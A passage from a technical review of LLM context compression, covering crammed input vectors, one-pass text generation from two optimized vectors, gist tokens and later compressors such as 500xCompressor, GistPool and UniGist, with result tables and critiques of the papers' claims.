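Tarasov and colleagues' experiment therefore conflicts with their summary for general readers on the conference website, where they write that the code "mostly hijacks" the model's attention. In the paper, they call the concentrated attention a symptom.

The knockouts do not show that steering and storage are separate. The same layers supply the text and cause the harm, and no setting removed one effect while keeping the other. The harm may simply occur because a vector that strongly favors one sequence of tokens stays in the context while the model is doing something else.

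### What the decoder contributes

How much a vector can hold also depends on the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues kept only a model's first few layers and fine-tuned them, and the next table gives the full results. Each figure is the average number of tokens reproduced perfectly under teacher forcing, and a dash means they did not run that test.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
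|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

SmolLM2-1.7B is the exception to the paper's claim that capacity rises steadily with depth and model size. Its capacity is lower with all 24 layers than with eight. It also has more capacity than every larger model at two and four layers, and more than SmolLM3-3B at every depth the researchers tested. Their comparison by model size includes Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B but leaves out SmolLM2.

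The full SmolLM2 model's low figure is probably due to the search. At a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the model held 455 tokens, the same as the eight-layer version. Fine-tuning also raised the figure from 273 tokens to 335 in a 16-layer version made from the model's first and last eight layers. The paper doesn't report the full model with the same fine-tuning, which would be the proper comparison.

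To separate width from depth, the researchers cut three SmolLM2 models to eight layers each. Their vectors, with widths of 576, 960 and 2,048, held 42, 85 and 429 tokens. The widest vector was 3.6 times as wide as the narrowest but held about ten times as many tokens. Extra storage space alone wouldn't explain that, so the wider models must also be better at unpacking what the vector contains. But the models had been trained separately, so width may not be the only difference.

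Storage space does matter when the layers do not have to share one input vector. Prefix tuning optimizes a separate vector for every layer. With this method, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4,096 tokens, about ten times as many as from one input vector, using 16 times as many numbers. The 8B model reproduced 8,192 tokens, and the test at the next length ran out of memory. These results concern a stack of vectors at one position and provide little evidence about a single hidden state.

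In one experiment, the researchers replaced one part of SmolLM2-1.7B at a time with random numbers. A vector could hold only 34 tokens when the output matrix, which turns final states into scores for each vocabulary entry, was random. It held 174 tokens with random input embeddings and 148 with every transformer layer random.

Those random layers had learned nothing about grammar or meaning, yet the search found a vector that made the network predict 148 tokens of a book correctly. Reciting a text from a vector therefore doesn't show that the vector represents the text's meaning. The pretrained layers help, since the intact model reaches more than twice that length, but some of the capacity comes from how easily an optimizer can find an input that produces a chosen output.

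### Is the text in the vector?

This is good evidence that a packed vector differs from how a model normally represents a text, but it doesn't show that the vector stores nothing.

A vector that steers a model through a thousand correct choices must contain the information needed to make them. The frozen model is the same for every text, so if two vectors make it produce different texts, the difference must come from the vectors. For an average book excerpt, a vector supplies Llama-3.1-8B with more than 4,000 bits that the model didn't already have. Kuratov and colleagues made the same point with random words and described the vector as an episodic memory.

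A packed vector is like a compressed file, which stores a whole document but can't be searched for a word until a program unpacks it. The frozen model can unpack the vector by reciting the text. The experiments on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU mostly don't test whether the model can also answer a question about the text without reciting it first. When the text is also in the context, a wrong answer shows that the vector interferes with answering, but not that the model can't use the vector's content.

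Two of the paper's tests give the model a vector without the text. In the first, SmolLM2-1.7B answered multiple-choice questions with only the vector as context. It scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, 30.9% on ARC-Easy and 22.9% on the harder ARC-Challenge, compared with 52.4%, 68.7% and 36.7% when it had the text and no vector.

These scores are near the 25% expected from guessing, but they are hard to interpret. The paper doesn't report the model's score with no context. Some wrong answers are implausible in themselves, so a model can score above 25% without knowing the question, and the 34.6% might reflect only that. The test also puts each ending directly after the vector. The search had optimized the vector to make the start of the text, "A man kneels beside", the most probable next words, so every ending is improbable in that position.

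For the other test, the researchers packed 32-token passages from 16 books and had SmolLM2-1.7B generate 64 tokens from each vector alone. The model first recited the passage and then had to continue it. Another language model rated 15 of the 16 recitations as adequate, ten of the continuations as relevant, and eight as coherent.

So the model can sometimes continue a packed text sensibly. But by the time it starts the continuation, the recited passage is in its context as ordinary text, and the model may be using that text instead of the vector. The study also doesn't compare these continuations with ones generated from the original passages, which a small model might not always continue coherently either.

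A direct test would ask the model a question it could answer only from the vector. For example, the prompt could contain a vector for "The dog chased the cat" in place of the sentence, followed by "Who chased the cat?" The model should answer "the dog" with this vector and "the fox" with a vector for "The fox chased the cat". Comparing its scores with those it gets with no vector and with the full sentence would show how much of the vector's content it can use. Tarasov and colleagues report no such experiment. Sastre and Rosá report that their attempts to use the stored text failed, but give no scores.

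Even a clear failure on that test would apply only to vectors made this way. Many vectors can reproduce the same text, and the loss measures only recitation, so the search does not favor vectors that the model can use in other ways.

Tarasov and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the model's hidden states at the text's positions toward the states it produces when given the same text without a vector. Applying this term to the first four layers of Llama-3.1-8B raised the average capacity from 1,438 tokens to 1,795.

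A separate set of runs extended the term to more layers. Capacity was still 1,487 tokens with 16 layers but fell to 665 with 24 and to 193 with all 32. Some loss is unavoidable in the last layers. Without a vector, the final state at each position encodes the model's ordinary guess about the next token, and the vector has to change that guess wherever it is wrong.

In the test with 16 books, vectors made with the extra term led to ten coherent continuations instead of eight, and twelve relevant ones instead of ten. A difference of two texts out of 16 could easily be chance, and the paper doesn't report HellaSwag or MMLU scores for these vectors.

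## Producing a whole text in one forward pass from two vectors

In cramming, the model reads its own earlier output as it generates each token, which helps it predict the easy words. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) tests whether reconstruction depends on this by having frozen models output every token of a text at once. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens in a single forward pass from two optimized input vectors.

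### The construction

The method uses two vectors, e and m. For a text of N tokens, the input is one copy of e followed by N − 1 copies of m. For "The dog chased the cat", that is

e, m, m, m, m

The model's top prediction should be "The" at the first position, "dog" at the second, and so on. The search for the vectors works as in cramming and runs for up to 5,000 steps.

No token of the text enters the input, so there is no difference between teacher forcing and greedy generation. A wrong first token doesn't cause errors in later tokens. A 362-token text that passes the 99% test has at most three wrong tokens, wherever they occur.

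The positions can still exchange some information. The position predicting "cat" can attend to mid-layer states at the four positions before it. But the model selects a token only after the last layer, so its final choice of "chased" can't help it predict "the".

### Why the model needs two vectors

Mezentsev and Oseledets tried several arrangements with Llama-3.2-1B on 50 book texts. The table gives the average share of correct tokens.

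| Input | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, e, e, e, … | 45% | 17% | 1% |
| first half e, second half m | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| e, m, e, m, … | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| e, m, m, m, … | 100% | 100% | 99% |

*StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a property of attention that explains why a single repeated vector fails. Llama models encode position relatively. The distance between two positions affects how well a query matches a key but does not change the values. If every input is the same vector, all the values are the same too, and averaging them with weights that sum to 1 gives that same value. Each layer then has the same output at every position, so the model predicts the same token throughout and can get at most one token of "The dog" right.

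Putting a different vector, e, before the copies of m breaks this symmetry. If an attention head weights all available positions equally, its output is half e and half m at the second position, one-third e at the third and one-fifth e at the fifth. Later layers can turn these mixtures into different tokens.

But symmetry can't fully explain the low accuracy. With the input e, e, m, m, symmetry only forces the first two outputs to match, so the model could still get three of the four tokens right, yet its accuracy was 12%. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model may also need a distinct vector to absorb the large share of attention that models normally give to the first position.

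The arrangement probably also limits the text's length, because late positions get nearly the same mixture of e and m and become hard to tell apart. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that when a token is repeated many times after a fixed opening, the state of its last copy converges to the state the token would have alone. They proved this for ordinary tokens, but the same averaging applies to copies of m. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) found in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* that attention to e is usually strongest at early positions and fades later, although the pattern varies by layer and head.

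### Which vector holds the text

Either of the two vectors, e or m, can encode the text while the other is shared across texts. Mezentsev and Oseledets tested this on 256 book passages of 256 tokens each. Average accuracy was 83% when all the passages shared m and 86% when they shared e, compared with about 98% when each passage had its own version of both. Taking the best of ten random starts for each passage raised accuracy to 99% or more in both shared cases.

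A shared m can hold only a small part of each passage. In Llama-3.2-1B, a vector has 32,768 bits of storage, or 128 bits for each of 256 passages. A book passage of this length has a cross-entropy of roughly 1,000 bits under that model, based on Kuratov and colleagues' figures. Most of the information must therefore be in e, or in m when the passages share e instead.

The paper calls one of the vectors universal for all texts, but the best-of-ten figures don't quite establish this. If each random start produced its own shared m, different passages may have succeeded with different versions of m.

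### How much depends on decoding in sequence

The next table gives the longest text each model reproduced with at least 99% accuracy. The last column repeats the results for one crammed vector, decoded token by token.

| Model | Text | One pass, separate e and m | One pass, separate e, shared m | Token by token, one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Books | 128 | 45 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | Books | 167 | 32 | 96 |
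| Pythia-1.4B | Books | 128 | 64 | 160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Books | 362 | 181 | 512 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Books | 512 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Books | 724 | 362 | 1,568 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random words | 256 | 181 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random words | 362 | 256 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random words | 512 | 256 | 792 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where each text has one vector of its own. On books, the one-pass method reaches 35% of the token-by-token length in Llama-3.2-1B, 25% in the 3B model and 23% in the 8B model. In the Pythia models, it reaches 33% to 56%. If two crammed vectors hold twice as much as one, comparing them with the one-pass method's separate e and m gives the same percentages for the Llama models.

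By these counts, sequential decoding accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the crammed length on books in the Llama models. This is probably an overestimate, because Mezentsev and Oseledets say that 5,000 steps were often too few for their search to converge. The ratios are also rough, because each length they tested is about 40% longer than the one before.

Mezentsev and Oseledets give a milder summary on their conference poster, where they write that one pass fits half as much information as token-by-token generation, measured by the total cross-entropy of the reproduced texts. In the paper, they add that the gap can be as large as fivefold on natural text and that the two methods give very similar results on random words. The token counts for the Llama models don't support the claim about random words, on which the 8B model reached 256 tokens in one pass with a shared m and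 792 token by token.

Predictable text also has less of an advantage in one pass than in cramming. In cramming, the 8B model's limit in bits was nearly the same for books and random words. In one pass with separate vectors, it reproduced 724 tokens of a book and 512 of random words, and the random text had about 1.8 times the total cross-entropy. The model also reproduced no more than 724 tokens of text it had generated itself, which should be especially easy for it to predict.

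We would expect this if the model doesn't have "once upon a" as input when it produces "time", because the vectors must then supply the predictable words as well as the surprising ones. But random words don't fit as well as prose, so the vectors don't simply list tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest in one place that the vectors encode something higher-level than tokens, and in another that the process relies mostly on low-level token patterns. Their results are compatible with a mixture of the two.

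A model can, in principle, produce dependent tokens all at once. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2026) proved that one call to a suitable model can represent any dependencies between tokens, provided that the inputs already determine what the tokens will be. Draxler, Will and colleagues train models for this purpose, whereas Mezentsev and Oseledets used models trained only to predict one token from the real ones before it, which may account for much of the shortfall.

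Decoding in one pass was 279 times faster on average than decoding token by token. Finding the vectors is still slow, at about 215 seconds for a 512-token text with the 8B model.

### Many solutions, joined by curves

As in cramming, different random starts lead to different vectors for the same text. To compare them, Mezentsev and Oseledets took 50 book passages as contexts and had a model write ten continuations of each. They optimized one e for each of the first nine continuations and ten for the tenth, all with the same m.

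Vectors for the same continuation were almost always closer to each other than vectors for different continuations, but they were still far apart. The cosine distances in the paper's plot start at roughly 0.7, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Tarasov and colleagues likewise found nearly perpendicular solutions in progressive cramming.

Vectors for two continuations of the same context were also somewhat closer than vectors for continuations of different contexts, partly because continuations of one context tend to resemble each other. To account for this, Mezentsev and Oseledets compared pairs of texts equally similar in wording, and separately pairs equally similar in meaning according to a sentence-embedding model. A small difference remained, though the groups overlapped heavily. They conclude that e contains some information about what might have come before the text. The difference could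 also arise because the continuations share a style or a set of names that these similarity measures only partly capture.

The solutions for one text are also connected. On a straight line between two of them, accuracy drops, as it does for crammed vectors. Mezentsev and Oseledets then tried a curve between the two solutions p₁ and p₂:

φ(τ) = (1 − τ)²p₁ + 2τ(1 − τ)π + τ²p₂

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from p₁ to p₂ and bends toward a third point, π, which was optimized to keep the reconstruction loss low along the whole curve. For ten solutions to each of five texts, this produced curves with perfect accuracy throughout, none more than 1.2 times as long as the straight line from p₁ to p₂.

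This is encouraging for training a network to produce such vectors directly, because the good vectors for a text aren't isolated from one another. But the optimizer needed the full text to find each curve, so the result doesn't show that a network could learn to produce these vectors for new texts. Crammed vectors may also be connected by curves, since Kuratov and colleagues tested only straight lines between them.

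### Do paraphrases get similar vectors?

Mezentsev and Oseledets tried once to access the vectors' content without first decoding it. They optimized e and m for 50 passages that Llama-3.2-1B had written, then used various combinations of the vectors as the start of a prompt and let the model continue normally. The output was either nonsense or sensible text unrelated to the passage and its context. Like crammed vectors, e and m are optimized only for reconstruction, so this failure doesn't show that they contain no meaning.

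Bondarenko and colleagues looked for meaning in the vectors by comparing those for variants of the same text. They took texts from Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses, and made 15 variants of each. Six contained typing errors or random changes of case, and nine were paraphrases by the language model Qwen3-4B. For every variant, they optimized a separate e and m with Llama-3.2-1B, stopping once 90% of the tokens were correct or after 2,000 steps.

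Bondarenko and colleagues then plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbors together where possible. The m vectors for variants of one text formed clearer clusters than the e vectors did. They conclude that m carries more of the meaning than e.

The plots are weak evidence for this, and the paper gives no numerical measure of the clustering. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that you can't always infer from such a plot how strongly the original data is clustered. In one example, the plot has two clear clusters although the original points are all nearly the same distance apart. In another, the plot is a shapeless blob although almost all of the data falls into two distinct groups. Both the clusters in m and the lack of them in e could therefore be misleading.

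Real clusters could also come from shared words instead of shared meaning. A paraphrase usually keeps the names and many of the content words of the original, so vectors that encode only words would cluster too. A better test would include pairs like "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", which have the same words but different meanings. The 90% threshold also lets a 50-token text pass with five wrong tokens. If one of those errors adds or drops a "not", the vectors may encode the opposite of what the text says.

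The experiment on grammar has a similar weakness. Bondarenko and colleagues generated seven classes of sentences, including simple and complex statements, questions and commands, and report that the vectors contain information correlated with the class. But questions share a question mark and often an opening word, so the correlation may come from these shared tokens rather than from syntax. The researchers suggest that e may carry more of the syntax but leave measurements to future work.

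The sharing experiments make it unlikely that e and m have fixed roles. Bondarenko and colleagues found that the weak semantic structure in e became more apparent when all texts shared one m. In that case, e has to supply nearly everything that distinguishes the texts.

### Imposing semantic structure

Bondarenko and colleagues also tried to make e reflect meaning by design. They computed a sentence embedding t for each text with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, started e at t, and added a penalty for moving away from its direction:

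penalty = 1 − cos(e, t)

With a weight of 0.02 on this penalty, reconstruction still mostly worked, but the final similarity between e and t was close to zero, even though the optimizer had started at the sentence embedding. A weight of 0.5 kept e closer to t but substantially lowered reconstruction accuracy. One likely reason is that directions in Qwen's embedding space have no particular meaning as inputs to Llama.

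Their second method avoids this problem by constraining only the similarities between texts. If two texts have similar sentence embeddings, their e vectors should be similar to the same degree. For texts i and j in a batch, the penalty is the average of

(cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) − cos(tᵢ, tⱼ))²

This brought the two sets of similarities much closer together without reducing reconstruction accuracy. The requirement is also much easier to meet, because a batch of six texts has only 15 pairs, while the six e vectors contain 12,288 numbers in total. The penalty never compares texts in different batches, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the similarities.

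The closeness of an unfamiliar e to other vectors is therefore an unreliable guide to its meaning. If e lies near the vectors for several texts about dogs, its text may also be about dogs, but it may share only some words with them, or a penalty during optimization may have pulled the vectors together. With the matching m and the model, one forward pass would produce the text itself.

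## Gist tokens and the storage they really use

Optimizing a vector for a single text takes thousands of passes through the model, and the model may then be unable to use the vector for anything but recitation. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) instead trained a model to compress a prompt in one forward pass into a form it can act on. They placed a new "gist" token after the prompt and fine-tuned the model to use information from the prompt only through that token's position. One gist token could replace a 26-token instruction with little loss in quality, but it passes on many more numbers than a single hidden state contains.

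### The attention mask

Gisting changes which tokens can attend to which. Suppose the prompt is "Translate to French", the input is "The cat", and the model should answer "Le chat". The gist token goes between the prompt and the input. Each row of the table shows where one token can attend.

| | Translate | to | French | gist | The | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | yes | | | | | |
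| to | yes | yes | | | | |
| French | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| gist | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| The | blocked | blocked | blocked | yes | yes | |
| cat | blocked | blocked | blocked | yes | yes | yes |

An ordinary causal mask would allow the six blocked cells. The same restriction applies to the tokens of the answer.

Apart from the mask, this is ordinary instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict the answer from the prompt and the input. The loss has no compression term. But if the gist position held nothing about the prompt, the model would have no information about whether to translate "The cat" or write a poem about it, and it would predict "Le chat" badly. Training therefore adjusts the weights until the gist position stores the instruction in a form that later positions can use.

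The gist token's embedding is the same for every prompt, so its hidden states differ between prompts only because of what attention adds in the layers above. After training, the model can compress a new instruction, and the software can delete the instruction's keys and values from the cache.

### Twenty-six tokens into one

Mu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model with a separate encoder and decoder, on about 130,000 examples. The 26-fold compression figure is the average length in tokens of the 252 human-written test prompts, each compressed into one gist token. Using two, five or ten gist tokens made little difference, and ten sometimes did worse than one.

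ChatGPT judged quality by choosing between the gist model's answer and the answer of a control model with the same training but no blocked cells. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. ChatGPT also compared the control model with models that received only one keyword from the instruction, or no instruction at all.

| Model and test prompts | One gist token | One keyword | No instruction |
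|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, new prompts | 49.7% | 29.3% | 25.4% |
| LLaMA-7B, human-written prompts | 45.8% | 24.6% | 22.2% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, new prompts | 46.2% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, human-written prompts | 42.5% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

Human raters also compared the gist models' answers with their controls' answers on 100 of the human-written prompts. They preferred the gist model's answer 52.3% of the time for LLaMA and 40.6% for FLAN-T5, so only the LLaMA version matched its control.

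The model can therefore act on a compressed instruction, which nobody has shown for crammed vectors, but it may lose the exact wording. When one prompt asked for a news category from a list, the gist version of FLAN-T5 output "Culture" instead of the listed "Arts & Culture". Comparing answers also can't reveal the loss of a detail that the answer didn't need.

### How many numbers one gist token passes on

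Later positions attend to the gist token's keys and values at every layer. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and each key or value contains 4,096 numbers, so one gist token passes on

32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers

This is 64 times the width of a hidden state. It does not include the final hidden state at the gist position, because no layer remains to compute keys and values from it. Some systems use both the final hidden state and the keys and values. *GistRank* (2026), a method for ranking search results, scores passages with one vector per gist position and uses the keys and values from each layer as the compressed passage.

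The 262,144 numbers are not all independent. Each layer computes both the key and the value from one hidden state, so the 8,192 numbers in the pair contain no more information than the 4,096 in that state. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) uses this redundancy to recompute deleted keys and values from saved residual-stream states, and the model's output matched its full-cache output on every token.

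In LLaMA-7B, the first layer's input is the gist token's fixed embedding, which holds no information about the prompt's words. One gist token can therefore pass on at most 31 hidden states' worth of information about them.

In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of query heads share their keys and values. *Cola2* (2026) points out that cache size in models like this depends on the width of the key-value heads, not the hidden width. Each key or value in Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 numbers.

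| | LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one key or value | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Keys and values in all 32 layers | 262,144 | 65,536 |
| Multiple of a hidden state's width | 64 | 16 |
| Most numbers that can vary independently with the prompt | 126,976 | 63,488 |
| The same, in hidden states | 31 | 15.5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer's key and value together have only 2,048 numbers, half as many as the hidden state they are computed from. There is therefore no double counting to remove, so the last two rows differ less than the row of totals.

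The 26-fold figure compares cache sizes. Mu and colleagues calculate that each token in LLaMA-7B's cache takes up 1.05 megabytes with 32-bit numbers, so compression shrinks the cache for a 26-token prompt from about 27 megabytes to one. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so the text of the prompt takes only about 390 bits, or 49 bytes, and the gist token's cache is more than 20,000 times as large as the text it replaces. The counting bound allows even one hidden state to hold more than a hundred such prompts. The experiment is therefore far from the limit of what a position can hold, and it doesn't show whether the gist token needs more than one of its hidden states.

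### 500xCompressor

The same accounting applies to *500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024), which reports a much higher compression ratio. It compresses passages of 96 to 480 tokens into 16, four or one special tokens, for ratios from 6 to 480. A copy of Llama-3-8B with a small set of trainable weights reads the passage and the special tokens. The original, unchanged model then receives the special tokens' keys and values from every layer. Li and colleagues trained the compressor first to make the original model regenerate the passage, then to make it answer questions.

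At the highest ratio, 480 tokens go into one token's keys and values, which hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 4,096 in a single hidden-state vector. Answer quality also falls. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Questions about | Full text | 16 tokens | 4 tokens | 1 token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New research abstracts (ArxivQA) | 55.9 | 40.8 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
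| Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD) | 70.7 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 42.9 |
| Relations between entities | 71.4 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| Several facts combined (HotpotQA) | 69.4 | 41.7 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| School reading tests (RACE) | 39.5 | 25.4 | 21.5 | 21.8 |

Li and colleagues summarize this as retaining 62% to 73% of the model's capabilities, which is probably generous. They don't report how the model scores with no text at all, so some of the retained performance could come from guessing or from facts the model already knew. The research abstracts are the cleanest test because they appeared after the model's training data ended, and on them one token keeps only 53% of the F1 score. The compressor also got question-answering training that the full-text model didn't.

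Many of the test passages are also shorter than the name "500x" suggests. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) reports that SQuAD paragraphs average 163 tokens.

When the compressor regenerates a passage, it makes plausible substitutions. In one 96-token abstract compressed into four tokens, "Kato complexes" became "Kato modules", and "sheaf" became "cycle module".

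Li and colleagues credit 500xCompressor's per-layer keys and values for its advantage over ICAE, an earlier compressor that passes on only input vectors. With one token each, 500xCompressor has an average F1 score of 39.0 and ICAE has 25.7. But one ICAE vector contains 4,096 numbers, a sixteenth of the 65,536 in a 500xCompressor token. With sixteen vectors, ICAE stores the same amount of data as one 500xCompressor token and scores higher, at 44.5.

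The next table puts three results on a common scale, though they come from different tests. With a gist token, the model only has to follow an instruction, while with a crammed vector it has to reproduce every word.

| Method | Tokens of text | Numbers passed on | Numbers per token of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist token, LLaMA-7B | 26 | 262,144 | about 10,100 |
| 500xCompressor, one token | 480 | 65,536 | 137 |
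| Crammed input vector, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,096 | 2.6 |

### Which tasks survive compression

Short instructions are an easy case for gist tokens. The most systematic study of long documents is *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-3.1-8B with gist tokens on 3 billion tokens of text, using one gist token for every 4 to 32 text tokens. The model processed documents in segments and kept only the gist tokens from earlier segments.

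In a comparison of three designs, the position of the gist tokens affected scores far more than how much each token could store. At a ratio of 4, the average score on seven kinds of long-context task was 29.3 when the gist tokens came at the end of each segment and passed on only their last hidden states, as input vectors. Passing on keys and values from every layer raised the score to just 30.9, although each gist token then supplied 16 times as many numbers. Spreading the gist tokens evenly through the text raised it to about 46, compared with 55.6 for full attention.

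The table gives scores for the best design.

| Task | Full attention | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 36.4 |
| Summarization | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
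| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Recalling exact strings | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |

Models can still answer questions about a document's general subject at a compression ratio of 32, but their exact recall scores drop by more than half at a ratio of only 4.

To see what the gist tokens contained, Deng and colleagues trained a second Llama model to reconstruct the stretch of text behind each one. It got 77% of the tokens right at a compression ratio of 4, 40% at 8 and 10% at 32. Multiplied by the length of each stretch, these rates give about three correct tokens per gist token at every ratio, although each gist token holds 65,536 numbers. If the decoder predicted each token from its own earlier output, an early mistake may have caused later ones, and the gist tokens could contain more than this result shows.

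### Three failure patterns

Deng and colleagues name three ways in which compressed models go wrong.

"Lost by the boundary" is a drop in quality at the start of each segment. A token late in a segment can attend to the uncompressed words just before it, but the first token can attend only to gist tokens. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model scored 50% to 52% in the study's ordinary test and 32% when its answer began at a boundary.

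"Lost if surprise" is the model's tendency to lose details that don't fit their surroundings. The researchers inserted a sentence about someone's "special food" into a document. The sentence was about either the document's own subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a compression ratio of 4, the model recalled the food about 90% of the time in both cases. At a ratio of 8, it recalled the food 51% of the time when the sentence fit the document and 36% when it didn't.

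In "lost along the way", the model starts reproducing an exact string correctly and then drifts from it. With 32-digit identifiers, full attention was as accurate on the whole string as on its first four digits, but the compressed model's accuracy fell by more than half between the fourth digit and the last.

Two changes to training together raised exact recall from 40.6 to 62.1 at a ratio of 4, but only from 11.9 to about 13 at a ratio of 32. One adds a loss for reconstructing the text behind each gist token, and the other gives more weight to tokens that are hard to predict without the earlier segments.

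### When extra storage doesn't help

A shortage of space can't explain all of these failures. Petrov and colleagues tested gisting on Google's Gemma 2 models with one gist token for each token of text, so the model only had to copy. On two of six datasets, the 2-billion-parameter model still did about as badly as a model that never received the text.

The larger 9-billion-parameter model did no better. The table shows the share of answers that Gemini judged wrong. A ratio of 2 means two text tokens per gist token. The texts average about 3,500 tokens in FairytaleQA, 350 in RACE and 300 in DROP.

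| | FairytaleQA | RACE | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 18.2% | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Plain gisting, ratio 2 | 70.6% | 33.5% | 60.6% |
| Averaging neighboring activations, ratio 2 | 36.8% | 12.6% | 29.6% |
| GistPool, ratio 2 | 40.2% | 10.8% | 16.6% |
| GistPool, ratio 10 | 38.2% | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| No text | 71.8% | 24.8% | 65.6% |

Averaging the activations of neighboring tokens beat a trained gist model. Petrov and colleagues give three reasons for this, and their method, GistPool, addresses each one.

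First, gisting delays information by a layer. Normally, later positions can read a text token's layer 5 output at layer 6. With gisting, layer 6 copies that output to the gist position, and later positions can read it only at layer 7. Shifting the gist activations down one layer removes the delay, but this alone barely helped.

Second, the same weights have to learn both copying and question answering. Giving compression its own set of weights improved most results.

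Third, a gist token at the end of a long text has trouble attending to one small part of it. Petrov and colleagues proved that if the weights and inputs stay within fixed bounds, attention can't single out one position in an arbitrarily long text, because the softmax spreads its weight more evenly as the text gets longer. GistPool spaces the gist tokens through the text and lets each attend only to the stretch just before it. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) reports a related problem in ICAE, whose compression tokens tend to attend to the same parts of a text and neglect the rest.

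### Compression ratios in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly spread gist tokens through the text. *UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the division into segments during training, so the model can't lower its loss by relying on uncompressed text in its segment. It always keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. At a compression ratio of 4, it scored 91.3 on synthetic recall tasks, compared with 99.3 for full attention and 61.8 for Activation Beacon, an older segment-based method. The boundary effect also disappeared.

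Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, placed gist tokens at the end of every sentence in the input to Llama-3.2-3B. Recall fell from 100 to 1 with one gist token per sentence, but was 30 with two, 90 with four and 95 with eight. Four per sentence gives an average compression ratio of about 6.

The next table compares average scores on two collections of long-context tasks, HELMET and LongBench. The LongBench figures come from *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens* (Mao, Li and Fox, 2026), the paper that proposes SSA.

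| Method | Model and benchmark | Ratio | Score | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Beacon | Llama-3.1-8B, HELMET | 4 | 51.8 | 63.9 |
| UniGist | Llama-3.1-8B, HELMET | 4 | 60.4 | 63.9 |
| UniGist | Qwen2-7B, LongBench | 8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| UniGist | Qwen2-7B, LongBench | 32 | 38.2 | 47.8 |
| SSA | Qwen2-7B, LongBench | 8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| SSA | Qwen2-7B, LongBench | 32 | 44.1 | 47.8 |

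UniGist loses about 5% of the full score at a compression ratio of 4, about 9% at a ratio of 8, and about 20% at a ratio of 32. At a ratio of 4, every four text tokens in Llama-3.1-8B still share 65,536 numbers. That is 16,384 numbers per text token, the size of four hidden states.

SSA loses less because it supplements the gist tokens with original keys and values. It uses the gist tokens as an index to find the stretches of text that best match the current query, then retrieves the keys and values for those stretches. Its ratio describes how much the model attends to at each step, and the full cache must still be stored. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes another compromise, in which one layer in four keeps full attention.

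There is a theoretical reason to keep the original text available. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) shows that once attention can retrieve individual tokens, how far a cache can shrink depends on what is known about later queries. A gist model has to compress a document before anyone asks about it, when the next question could concern the plot or a single digit of a serial number.

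## Encoders that write a passage into a few input vectors

A gist token passes on keys and values from every layer, which can store far more than one hidden state. Other compressors pass on only input vectors, which they compute in one forward pass, even for new texts. The best known is the in-context autoencoder (ICAE), which Ge, Hu and colleagues introduced in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023). They trained it to turn 512 tokens into 128 vectors that an unmodified LLaMA model can take as input in place of the text.

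### How the in-context autoencoder works

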